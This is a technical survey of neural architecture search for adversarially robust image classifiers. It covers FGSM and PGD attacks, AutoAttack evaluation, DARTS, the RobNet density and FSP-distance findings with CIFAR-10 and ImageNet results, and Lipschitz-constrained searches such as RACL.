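# Neural architecture search for adversarial robustness

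## Adversarial training and architecture search

Neural architecture search for adversarial robustness uses automated search to find neural networks whose structure helps them withstand adversarial attacks. Adversarial training modifies how a network learns its weights, so that small malicious alterations to an input are less likely to change its prediction. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a network's operations and the connections between them. Researchers began to combine the two in 2019, almost always on image classifiers and mostly on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes.

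### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal version. Let $g$ be a classifier that computes one score per class, and let $x$ be an image that $g$ correctly puts in class $c$. A valid image $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

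$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \leq \varepsilon .$$

In this literature, the distance $d$ is usually the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ distance), and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Digital images commonly store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most eight levels.

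Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small perturbations can fool networks because networks behave in a largely linear way. Suppose a weighted sum has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. An attacker who shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so shifting each by 8/255 moves the sum by about 96 times the average weight size, although no pixel changes much.

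The same reasoning gave them an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. FGSM computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and jumps straight to the edge of the budget:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

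### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack: find the perturbation $\delta$ that hurts most. The outer minimum is training: find weights for which even that perturbation does little harm. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a smaller version of the FGSM step:

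$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge. Their CIFAR-10 recipe used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. With this budget, a pixel with value 100 may range from 92 to 108. PGD starts at a random point in that range, say 105. If the loss rises as the pixel brightens, the first step takes it to 107. A second step in the same direction gives 109, which the projection cuts to 108. All pixels move at once, and the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step because it may differ at the new point.

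After the last step, the network's weights are updated as usual on the perturbed batch. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the inner maximization is solved exactly. Real networks meet neither condition, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments. New attacks have to be computed for every batch because they target the current weights. Networks trained on one-step FGSM examples at this budget overfitted to that narrow kind of example and had no robustness to PGD.

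### A robust accuracy belongs to an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a stated attack at a stated budget, and it depends heavily on the attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same weights and budget, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. An architecture with 52% under seven-step PGD could therefore be more or less robust than one with 48% under 20-step PGD.

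More steps don't fully solve the problem, because PGD can fail no matter how many it takes. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss becomes so small that floating-point arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this. The scaling doesn't change any classifications, so the network looks robust but is as easy to fool as before.

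Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such cases. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method on a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

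AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of 49 published models without random components, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The ranking of the models also changed. A defence with a reported robust accuracy of 68.7% fell to 36.45%, below a network trained by the Mądry recipe, which fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test that every new defence should pass, not as the strongest possible attack. Its fixed settings are at least as useful as its strength for comparing architectures, since no one can tune them to favour a preferred network.

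### The parts of an architecture search

NAS starts from a set of permitted architectures $\mathcal{A}$ and looks for the one with the lowest validation loss after training. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field, write this as

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{with} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

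The set $\mathcal{A}$ is the search space, which commonly holds from a few thousand to more than $10^{20}$ architectures. A small space of hand-picked good choices is easy to search but leaves little to discover, while a less restricted one takes longer to explore but might contain something new. The search strategy decides which candidates to look at, for instance by evolution (mutate the best so far, drop the worst or the oldest) or by gradient descent. The third part, evaluation, estimates how good a candidate is. The obvious method is to train every candidate in full, but this takes a lot of compute, and much NAS research has gone into avoiding it. Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *HERCULES*, still divide the field into these three parts, and they list scores that need no training among the current shortcuts.

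Most of the searches for robust networks use a cell-based space. A cell is a small graph that the designer repeats to build the whole network, so the search only has to find one or two cells. In the version that Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, made standard, each node is a feature map (an array of intermediate values) and each edge carries an operation. A node adds up what arrives from all earlier nodes:

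$$x^{(j)} = \sum_{i<j} o^{(i,j)}\big(x^{(i)}\big).$$

The cell has two input nodes, four intermediate nodes and an output node, with 14 possible edges between the input and intermediate nodes. The input nodes hold the outputs of the two preceding cells, and the output node concatenates the intermediate nodes. Each edge has eight candidate operations: four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, the identity (which passes its input on unchanged) and "zero" (no connection). The search produces a normal cell and a reduction cell, which halves the image resolution at two points in the network. White and colleagues estimate that this space contains about $10^{18}$ architectures.

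Training $10^{18}$ networks separately is infeasible, so a supernet combines all the candidates into one large network, in which each candidate is a subgraph and all candidates share the same weights. In the simplest scheme, the researcher draws a random candidate for each batch of data and updates only the weights that candidate uses. Afterwards, any candidate can inherit its weights from the supernet and be tested without further training. This assumes that ranking candidates by inherited weights gives roughly the same order as ranking them after proper training. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, took four cells from repeated DARTS searches and trained them from scratch. The cell that led after 100 epochs (passes through the training data) came last after 600. Shared weights are a noisier signal than 100 epochs of a network's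 own training, so rankings based on them call for even more caution.

### DARTS, step by step

DARTS (short for differentiable architecture search) replaces the choice among operations by a blend of them. On each edge it gives every candidate operation $o$ a number $\alpha_o$, an architecture parameter, and computes all the operations at once, weighted by a softmax:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\, o(x).$$

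The architecture is now a list of continuous numbers that gradient descent can adjust. Every $\alpha$ starts at zero, so all operations get an equal share.

Liu and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images in half. One half trains the ordinary weights $w$ and the other serves as validation data for the architecture parameters $\alpha$. This is the two-level problem written above, with $\alpha$ in place of $a$. Solving it exactly would mean training the network to convergence before every adjustment of $\alpha$, so DARTS assumes that a single training step is close enough:

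$$w^*(\alpha) \approx w - \xi \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha).$$

It then alternates between a step on $\alpha$ to lower the validation loss and a step on $w$ to lower the training loss. Setting $\xi = 0$ gives a first-order version that needs less computation, but it led to a test error of 3.00% on CIFAR-10, against 2.76% for the full method. Splitting the data matters more than this refinement. When Liu and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ and $w$ on all the data together, the error rose to 3.56% or 4.16%, depending on the procedure, both worse than they got by picking architectures at random.

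When the search ends, DARTS turns the blend into an actual network. For each intermediate node, it keeps the two strongest operations other than "zero", from two different earlier nodes, and deletes the rest. Every finished cell therefore has exactly eight connections. The search decides where they go but not how many there are, which limits what such cells can show about connectivity. DARTS also discards the search weights. Liu and colleagues searched with a network of 8 cells, then stacked 20 copies of the chosen design and trained them from scratch for 600 epochs. The published accuracy is that of this retrained network, which differs in size, weights and wiring from the one that guided the search. Liu and colleagues themselves named the gap between the blend and the final architecture as a weakness.

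### Why the combination is expensive

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per batch. Each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. With seven PGD steps and the weight update, each batch needs eight pairs of passes, so seven-step PGD training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

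Architecture search multiplies the computation needed for adversarial training. First-order DARTS uses two forward-backward passes per iteration, one for $w$ and one for $\alpha$. With a seven-step attack on both batches, it would use sixteen, each through a supernet that computes every candidate operation on every edge. Searches that train candidates separately also need much more computation. The random-search baseline in *DARTS* trained 24 architectures for about four GPU hours each, or four GPU days in total. With eight times as many passes, it would take roughly 32 GPU days. Much of the design of robust searches, including shared weights and faster substitutes for the attack, is intended to reduce this computation.

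### Random search as the control

When a search finds a cell that beats a well-known hand-designed network, the search method may have worked well, or the search space may be so good that almost any cell in it would have won. Comparing the method with random search can distinguish these explanations. Random search trains architectures drawn at random from the same space and keeps the one that does best on validation data. It is a strong baseline because, as White and colleagues point out, the best of $k$ random candidates lies on average in the top $100/k$ per cent of the space, so 24 draws reach about the top 4%. A simpler control is the average accuracy of random architectures, which shows how accurate architectures from the space are without any search.

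The DARTS results show how much the quality of the baseline matters. In the original comparison, DARTS had 2.76% error and random search had 3.29%. Li and Talwalkar then gave random search shared weights and a compute budget close to that of DARTS. It reached 2.85%, compared with 2.78% in their rerun of DARTS, with a spread of about 0.1 points on each figure. Over six independent runs, their method averaged 2.92%. Most of the original gap had come from a weak baseline. Random search probably comes this close to DARTS because, as White and colleagues note, accuracies in the DARTS search space vary so little that a sophisticated search can hardly improve on a typical random cell.

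In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches on progressively larger and harder search spaces for image classification and object detection, and found that weight-sharing search won by a substantial margin on some large, realistic tasks. Whether search beats random selection therefore depends on the space and the task. Results for clean accuracy don't establish whether it does so for robust accuracy, where the spread between architectures could be wider or narrower. Testing this requires repeating the comparison with random networks that are adversarially trained in the same way as the searched one.

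### The question in 2019

Mądry and colleagues had observed that, once the permitted perturbations are fixed, the lowest adversarial loss a network can reach depends entirely on its architecture. They varied network size and found that larger networks reached lower adversarial loss, while very small ones trained against PGD sometimes learned only to predict the same class for every image. In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, which introduced the RobNet networks, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied which patterns of connection make a network robust, including under a fixed parameter budget. Measuring how much robustness architecture alone can add requires giving every network in a comparison the same adversarial training, as Mok, Na and colleagues (2021) later did for all the architectures they tested in *AdvRush*.

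## RobNet: sampling from an adversarially trained supernet, 2019–2020

Guo and colleagues mainly wanted to learn what robust networks have in common, not to find the single most robust one, so they needed robust accuracies for many architectures. Adversarially training 1,000 networks for 200 epochs each, as they did for their final models, would have taken 200,000 epochs. Instead, they trained one supernet, drew 1,000 networks from it and trained each for three more epochs, which took 3,000 epochs in addition to the supernet's training.

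### A search space with room for dense cells

The cell uses the DARTS layout, which has 14 possible edges. Guo and colleagues cut the list of operations from eight to three: a 3×3 separable convolution, the identity and "zero". The shorter list reduced the computation needed to train the supernet adversarially. A separable convolution filters each channel on its own and then mixes the channels at each pixel. With 64 channels, it uses 4,672 weights, compared with 36,864 for an ordinary 3×3 convolution.

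Finished DARTS cells all have eight connections, but the number varies in the RobNet space because an edge can carry the convolution, the identity, both or neither. An edge with both computes $x + \text{conv}(x)$, the residual connection used in ResNets. The space also includes cells in which each node receives the outputs of all earlier nodes, much like the layers within a block of DenseNet, a hand-designed network.

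Each architecture parameter is now either 0 or 1. A cell has 14 edges with two parameters each, so there are $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, possible cells, including one that is empty. In the first experiments, all cells in a network had the same design.

### From the supernet to 1,000 networks

For each batch of training images, the procedure was:

1. Turn all 28 switches on.
2. Turn some of them off at random, which leaves a sub-network.
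3. Run seven steps of PGD against this sub-network, with a step size of 2/255.
4. Update the sub-network's weights once on the perturbed images.

Each attack targets the currently sampled sub-network, so the shared weights are trained on adversarial examples for many different architectures. Turning operations off at random also keeps them from becoming dependent on one another.

A supernet trained on one-step FGSM examples would have needed much less computation. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tried this in a nearly identical search space in *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity*. They ranked 200 random architectures twice, once with a supernet trained and tested using FGSM and once with a supernet trained and tested using seven-step PGD. The rank correlation between the two was 0.085, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. When they trained with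 PGD and used FGSM only to test the candidates, the correlation with the all-PGD ranking was 0.97. The multi-step attack therefore justifies its extra computation during supernet training, but not when ranking the candidates afterwards.

After training the supernet, Guo and colleagues drew 1,000 random sub-networks with their inherited weights, fine-tuned each adversarially for three epochs and attacked it with PGD on validation images. Fine-tuning greatly increased robust accuracy. They attributed this to the inherited weights being shared by all candidates and therefore not perfectly suited to any of them.

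Batch normalization is a likely second cause. Its layers rescale a network's activations using running averages of their mean and variance, and in a supernet these averages mix the statistics of many sub-networks. Ning and colleagues got meaningless accuracies until they recomputed the averages for each candidate, which required only ten batches of images and no changes to the weights. They also found that three epochs of fine-tuning did not bring their candidates up to the accuracies reported in the RobNet paper.

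The 1,000 fine-tuned networks averaged 50.3% robust accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' histogram, they range from about 42% to 52%, with most near 50%. A typical random cell was therefore only about two points below the best, and most of the variation lay in a tail of weak cells.

### Denser cells were more robust

To see which operations mattered, Guo and colleagues labelled the 300 most robust networks +1 and the 300 least robust −1, and left out the 400 in between. They then fitted a linear classifier to the switches:

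$$\text{score}(\alpha) = b + \sum_{m=1}^{28} w_m\, \alpha_m .$$

The classifier labels a cell robust if its score is positive, so a positive weight $w_m$ means that turning on operation $m$ makes a cell more likely to be labelled robust. Nearly all the weights were positive, and the classifier labelled 98.7% of the 600 networks correctly.

That figure is training accuracy: the same 600 networks served to fit the classifier and to test it. I would be wrong to blame memorization, though,

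 since a linear rule with 29 adjustable numbers is far too simple to fit 600 arbitrary labels. The pattern in the sample is probably real. But leaving out the middle 400 removed the hardest cases, so 98.7% overstates how well the switches predict robustness across the whole sample.

Positive weights almost everywhere suggest that the number of operations matters more than their exact places. Guo and colleagues therefore defined architecture density as

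$$D = \frac{\sum_{i,j,k} \alpha_k^{(i,j)}}{|E|},$$

where $\alpha_k^{(i,j)}$ is the switch for operation $k$ on the edge from node $i$ to node $j$. The numerator counts operations, of which 28 are possible, so $|E|$ has to be 28 if $D$ is to stay between 0 and 1. A cell that uses 18 of its 28 possible operations then has a density of 18/28 = 0.64.

The paper also describes density in words as the share of possible edges in use, and puts the number of possible edges at 14. By this definition, the same 18 operations give a density of 9/14 = 0.64 if they sit in pairs on nine edges, but 14/14 = 1 if they are spread over all 14. The published plot may use this definition. Its density axis runs from 0.65 to 0.79, a range that includes the average of 0.75 expected from counting edges if each operation were included independently with probability 1/2. Counting operations would give an average of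 0.5.

In the plot, robust accuracy rises with density on either count. Guo and colleagues call the correlation strong but don't report a coefficient, and the density axis is too narrow to include very sparse cells.

### Density and size

A denser cell usually has more weights, because half of the 28 switches control convolutions, which hold nearly all of a cell's weights. Guo and colleagues sampled 100 cells in each of three budgets (fewer than seven convolutions, eight to ten, and more than eleven). They found that robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of convolutions, with clear differences between the budgets. The density plot pools cells of all sizes, so it can't separate the effect of more connections from the effect of more weights.

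The classifier provides some evidence that size isn't the whole explanation. Fourteen of its 28 inputs are identity operations, which have no weights of their own. Nearly all the coefficients were positive, so most of those for the identity must have been too. Extra connections therefore seem to have helped even where they added no parameters. Alternatively, identity connections may make a network easier to train, which would matter a lot when each network gets only three epochs of its own.

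Other experiments suggest that parameter count alone is a poor guide to robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017), a forerunner of this work, reports on 9,360 networks from an architecture search, each trained for ten epochs. Accuracy under FGSM correlated only weakly with parameter count but strongly with clean accuracy. Among networks with clean accuracy above 85%, accuracy under attack still varied over a range of 22 points. The link to clean accuracy means that RobNet's dense cells may also be more robust simply because they learn the task better. The density analysis can't rule this out because it uses only robust accuracy.

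In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept the block type fixed and varied the depth of the three stages of a WideResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer. They adversarially trained all 125 combinations. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under PGD-20 differed by around six points, and some were more robust than networks with over 80 million. The best combination had few blocks in the last stage and half the parameters of the standard design. Huang and colleagues point out that the RobNet search varied connections inside the cell but not depth or width, which may matter more.

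### Convolutions on direct edges

Guo and colleagues' second finding was that, in the small and medium budgets, robust accuracy rose with the share of a cell's convolutions that lay on direct edges. A direct edge joins a node to the next one in order, and a skip edge jumps over at least one node. With the two input nodes numbered first, four of the 14 edges are direct. In the large budget they saw no clear relation, and suggested that dense connection matters most there.

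A simpler reason may be that the direct share varies too little to show an effect clearly, even if one exists. Nearly every edge has a convolution in a cell with 12 or more of them, so the share can only lie between about 17% and 33%.

Depth could explain the finding for smaller cells. Convolutions on all four direct edges form a chain, so the signal passes through four in a row. If each convolution instead leads from an input node to a different intermediate node, the four run side by side, which makes the cell shallower with the same number of weights. The experiment didn't vary depth and position separately, so the advice to use direct edges might just be advice to make small networks deeper.

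### Rankings from shared weights

All these findings come from networks that inherited their weights from one supernet. Guo and colleagues skipped retraining the 1,000 networks because they wanted to compare many architectures, and they relied on earlier work with ordinary training in which supernet rankings nearly matched those from separate training. *Single Path One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Uniform Sampling* (2019) lists the imperfect match between the two rankings as a limitation of its own supernet and reports a better match in simpler search spaces. The RobNet space has only two real operations per edge, so it should be one of the easier cases.

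In *Tiny Adversarial Multi-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) also trained a supernet adversarially, to find networks small enough for mobile devices. The networks they selected did better when trained from scratch than when fine-tuned from the supernet, so fine-tuned accuracies can be too low. Architectures can still be ranked correctly if they all lose about the same amount of accuracy, but the ranking may be wrong if dense cells lose less than sparse ones.

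Ning and colleagues found a bias of this kind. With 44 initial channels, the architectures in their supernet needed from 304 to 1,344 million floating-point operations (FLOPs) per image, and those that needed more tended to do better. A designer with a fixed compute budget could widen the smaller of two architectures until both needed the same number of FLOPs, and their ranking might then change. In one example, they scored two architectures by the average of clean and robust accuracy. In a 24-channel supernet, the first scored 0.594 and needed 329 million FLOPs, while the second scored 0.572 and needed 261 million. In a 64-channel supernet, the second led by 0.648 to 0.636 and still needed fewer FLOPs.

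To correct for this, they trained eight supernets of different widths, scored each candidate in all of them and fitted a curve of score against FLOPs. The search then compared candidates by their predicted scores at a target number of FLOPs. At about 1,560 million FLOPs, the final network, MSRobNet-1560, averaged 53.1% robust accuracy under PGD-100 over four training runs. A network from an ordinary one-supernet search, widened to the same FLOPs, had 52.6%. The bias can reverse the order of individual candidates, but correcting it raised the final network's robust accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

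Training every cell separately would show which cells in a given space are most robust. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later did this in a much smaller space, where the most robust cells had 3×3 convolutions on most of their edges.

### Feature flow and the choice of RobNet-free

Guo and colleagues then let every cell have its own design. With roughly $10^8$ options per cell, a network of $L$ cells has about $(10^8)^L$ possible designs, or $10^{80}$ for ten cells. Fine-tuning every sampled candidate took a lot of compute, so they looked for a test that took little compute and could reject bad candidates first.

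Their test measures how far an attack disturbs the relation between a cell's input and its output. It uses the flow of solution procedure (FSP) matrix, a tool from research on training one network to imitate another. Let $F^{\text{in}}_{l,s,t}$ be the vector of channel values at position $(s,t)$ in the input of cell $l$, and $F^{\text{out}}_{l,s,t}$ the same for its output. For feature maps of height $h$ and width $w$, the matrix is

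$$G_l(x) = \frac{1}{hw} \sum_{s=1}^{h} \sum_{t=1}^{w} F^{\text{in}}_{l,s,t}(x)\, F^{\text{out}}_{l,s,t}(x)^{\top} .$$

Each entry pairs one input channel with one output channel and averages their product over all positions. The FSP distance compares the matrix for a clean image $x$ with the matrix for its adversarial version $x'$, averaged over $N$ images:

$$L_l^{\text{FSP}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \big\| G_l(x) - G_l(x') \big\|_2^2 .$$

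If a cell has one input channel, one output channel and two positions, with input values 1 and 2 and output values 3 and 1, then $G = (1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 1)/2 = 2.5$. If an attack leaves the input values unchanged but changes the output values to 2 and 2, $G$ becomes $(2 + 4)/2 = 3$, and the squared distance between the two values of $G$ is 0.25.

In 50 sampled networks without fine-tuning, the FSP distance in the deeper cells rose with the gap between clean and robust accuracy. This is the basis for the paper's third finding, that a robust network has a small FSP distance in its deep cells. However, the evidence links a small distance only to a small gap, which can occur even when robust accuracy is low. A network with 40% clean and 35% robust accuracy has a gap of 5 points, while one with 83% and 53% has a gap of 30 and is far more useful. The distance also depends on the scale of the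 activations. Halving all of a cell's input and output values would shrink $G$ to a quarter and the distance to a sixteenth, without changing how easily an attacker could fool the network.

FSP distance may still work as a first filter, since fine-tuning and a direct robustness test follow. Guo and colleagues sampled 300 networks, averaged the FSP distance over the last ten cells of each and rejected those above 0.006. They fine-tuned the remaining 68 for three epochs and chose the one with the highest robust accuracy, which they named RobNet-free. They didn't fine-tune the 232 rejected networks, so it is unknown how many of those were good candidates.

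RobNet-small, RobNet-medium and RobNet-large came from the earlier search space, where all cells are the same. Guo and colleagues discarded cells with a density below 0.5 and required a portion of direct convolutions above 0.5. In the largest cells, that portion must be the share of direct edges that carry a convolution, because at most four of the 12 convolutions can be direct. They fine-tuned 50 cells per budget and kept the best one for each. RobNet-large-v2 uses the RobNet-large cell with more channels and more layers of cells. The search is random sampling with filters, without evolution or gradient descent over architectures, and Guo and colleagues present the results as representative designs, not as the best in the space.

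### Results on CIFAR-10

For the final comparison, Guo and colleagues used the same settings to train the RobNets and several hand-designed networks for 200 epochs with seven-step PGD and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 78.38% | 45.60% | 45.10% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.52 | 79.15% | 45.84% | 45.35% |
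| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.48 | 86.43% | 47.10% | 46.90% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.95 | 82.72% | 47.93% | 47.46% |
| RobNet-small | 4.41 | 78.05% | 48.32% | 48.07% |
| RobNet-medium | 5.66 | 78.33% | 49.13% | 48.96% |
| RobNet-large | 6.89 | 78.57% | 49.44% | 49.24% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.42 | 85.69% | 50.53% | 50.26% |
| RobNet-free | 5.49 | 82.79% | 52.74% | 52.57% |

RobNet-free leads the best hand-designed network by 5.1 points under PGD-100, with almost the same clean accuracy. This headline result isn't good evidence that denser connections improve robustness, because RobNet-free was selected using the FSP filter and fine-tuned accuracy, not a density threshold. RobNet-large, which had to pass a density threshold, is a closer test. It has nearly as many parameters as DenseNet-121 and leads it by 1.8 points, but its clean accuracy is 4.2 points lower.

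Adding parameters to the same cell raised clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. RobNet-large-v2 has almost five times as many parameters as RobNet-large, but its accuracy is 7.1 points higher on clean data and only 1.0 point higher under PGD-100.

Guo and colleagues also cite DenseNet-121 in support of dense connection, because it has a fifth as many parameters as WideResNet-28-10 and is 0.56 points more robust. That margin is weak support, since Ning and colleagues saw standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points under PGD-100 when they trained their own networks four times. Their figures also show that RobNet-free is less efficient than its parameter count suggests. It has half as many parameters as ResNet-18 but needs about 40% more computation, 1,560 million FLOPs against 1,110 million.

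The RobNets kept their lead when Guo and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps to 1,000. Guo and colleagues also trained a second copy of each network, built adversarial examples against the copy and tested them on the original. RobNet-free classified 63.17% of these correctly and ResNet-18 54.28%. The transferred examples fooled RobNet-free less often than direct PGD did. If they had fooled it more often, that would have been a sign that PGD was failing on it. These checks are weaker than AutoAttack, which Mok and colleagues later ran on a retrained RobNet-free.

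A better architecture can also be combined with other defences, such as feature denoising, which adds blocks that filter noise from a network's intermediate feature maps. Feature denoising raised accuracy under the PGD-100 attack by 0.7 points for both ResNet-18 and RobNet-large, and raised the clean accuracy of RobNet-large by 5.5 points.

### Results on other datasets

Guo and colleagues searched only on CIFAR-10, then trained the same designs from scratch on other datasets. RobNet-free's lead over ResNet-50 in accuracy under PGD-100 varied widely. It scored 55.59% against 47.23% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, but only 23.87% against 22.38% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, and 20.87% against 19.12% on Tiny-ImageNet. The only baselines in these comparisons were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which left out the two strongest hand-designed networks from CIFAR-10.

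Ordinary adversarial training required too much computation on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Guo and colleagues instead used "free" adversarial training, which requires less because it updates the perturbation and the weights from the same gradient computation. They also lowered the perturbation budget to 4/255.

| Network on ImageNet | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
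|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.52 | 60.20% | 32.76% | 31.81% |
| ResNet-101 | 42.52 | 63.34% | 35.38% | 34.32% |
| ResNet-152 | 58.16 | 64.44% | 36.99% | 35.99% |
| RobNet-large | 12.76 | 61.26% | 37.16% | 37.14% |

RobNet-large beats ResNet-50 by 5.3 points with about half the parameters, a much larger gain than on CIFAR-100. It beats ResNet-152 by 1.2 points. Oddly, going from 10 to 100 PGD steps lowered each ResNet's accuracy by about one point, but RobNet-large's by only 0.02. Perhaps PGD had already found nearly all the successful perturbations after ten steps, or perhaps it had stalled. A gradient-free attack could distinguish the two.

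### ResNet-18 with better training

The RobNet comparison used the same training recipe for all networks, but it suited ResNet-18 poorly. Ning and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs instead of 200, cut the learning rate later, and changed other settings. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 51.5% under PGD-100, compared with 78.38% and 45.10% in the RobNet paper. Part of the difference may come from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as adversarial training continues.

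The change of recipe added 6.4 points, more than RobNet-free's lead over DenseNet-121. RobNet-free's 1.1-point lead over ResNet-18 may understate its advantage. It probably didn't get the improved recipe, since the CIFAR-10 figures that Ning and colleagues list for it match the published ones.

Their results on two other datasets allow a fairer comparison. On CIFAR-100, RobNet-free had 30.8% accuracy under PGD-100 and ResNet-18 had 29.7%, but ResNet-18's clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher. On SVHN, where all the networks were trained identically, RobNet-free led ResNet-18 by 56.9% to 48.8%. But it led MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network for phones with less than half as many parameters, by only three points, with MobileNetV2 at 53.9%. RobNet-free also beat MSRobNet-1560 by 2.7 points on SVHN, although MSRobNet-1560 was more accurate on CIFAR-10, the dataset used for both searches.

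## Searches that limit how far a perturbation can grow, 2020–2022

Guo and colleagues had to attack each candidate to find out how robust it was. From 2020, other researchers tried to build robustness into differentiable search. They added a measure of how much a small change to an image can grow as it passes through the network, so that gradient descent would favour cells that keep the growth small.

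### Why a small Lipschitz constant limits the attacker

A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $\lambda$ if its output never changes by more than $\lambda$ times the change in its input:

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \leq \lambda \|x' - x\| .$$

Dong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, linked this constant to the architecture parameters of a DARTS-style search. They named their method RACL, for robust architecture with confidence learning. Let $F$ be the function that takes an image to the network's loss on it, with Lipschitz constant $\lambda_F$. If the attacker's perturbation $\delta$ has size at most $\varepsilon$, then

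$$F(x+\delta) \leq F(x) + \lambda_F\, \varepsilon .$$

If the loss on a clean image is 0.3 and $\lambda_F \varepsilon$ is 0.2, no permitted attack can push the loss above 0.5. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, so that probability stays at or above $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ and the network still classifies the image correctly.

Both terms on the right matter, because a network that gives the same output for every image has a constant of zero but is useless. RACL therefore minimizes the classification loss subject to a limit on $\lambda_F$.

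A large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that a network is easy to fool. Suppose a classifier has a single input, with one class at 0 and the other at 1. Its output is flat near both points and rises linearly from 0 to 1 between 0.49 and 0.51. The Lipschitz constant is 50, but an attacker who can move the input by up to 0.2 can't change the predicted class. The constant is the function's maximum slope, even if that slope occurs where there are no images.

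### From one operation to the whole network

RACL uses two sets of architecture parameters, as in PC-DARTS, a variant of DARTS that needs less memory. On the edge from node $i$ to node $j$, $\alpha_o^{(i,j)}$ weights operation $o$, and $\beta^{(i,j)}$ weights the edge as a whole:

$$I^{(j)} = \sum_{i<j} \beta^{(i,j)} \sum_{o} \alpha_o^{(i,j)}\, o\big(I^{(i)}\big).$$

Dong and colleagues give each operation a constant $\lambda_o$:

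- 0 for "zero";
- 1 for the identity and for max pooling;
- $S^{-0.5}$ for average pooling with stride $S$, which is 1 at stride 1;
- the spectral norm of the weight matrix for a convolution.

The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. Computing it exactly at every step would take too long, so RACL approximates it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, and rescales the result. The vector turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. For a matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the starting vector (1, 1) gives an estimate of 2.24. One round turns the vector to the direction of (9, 1) and raises the estimate to 2.98, and a second round raises it to 3.00.

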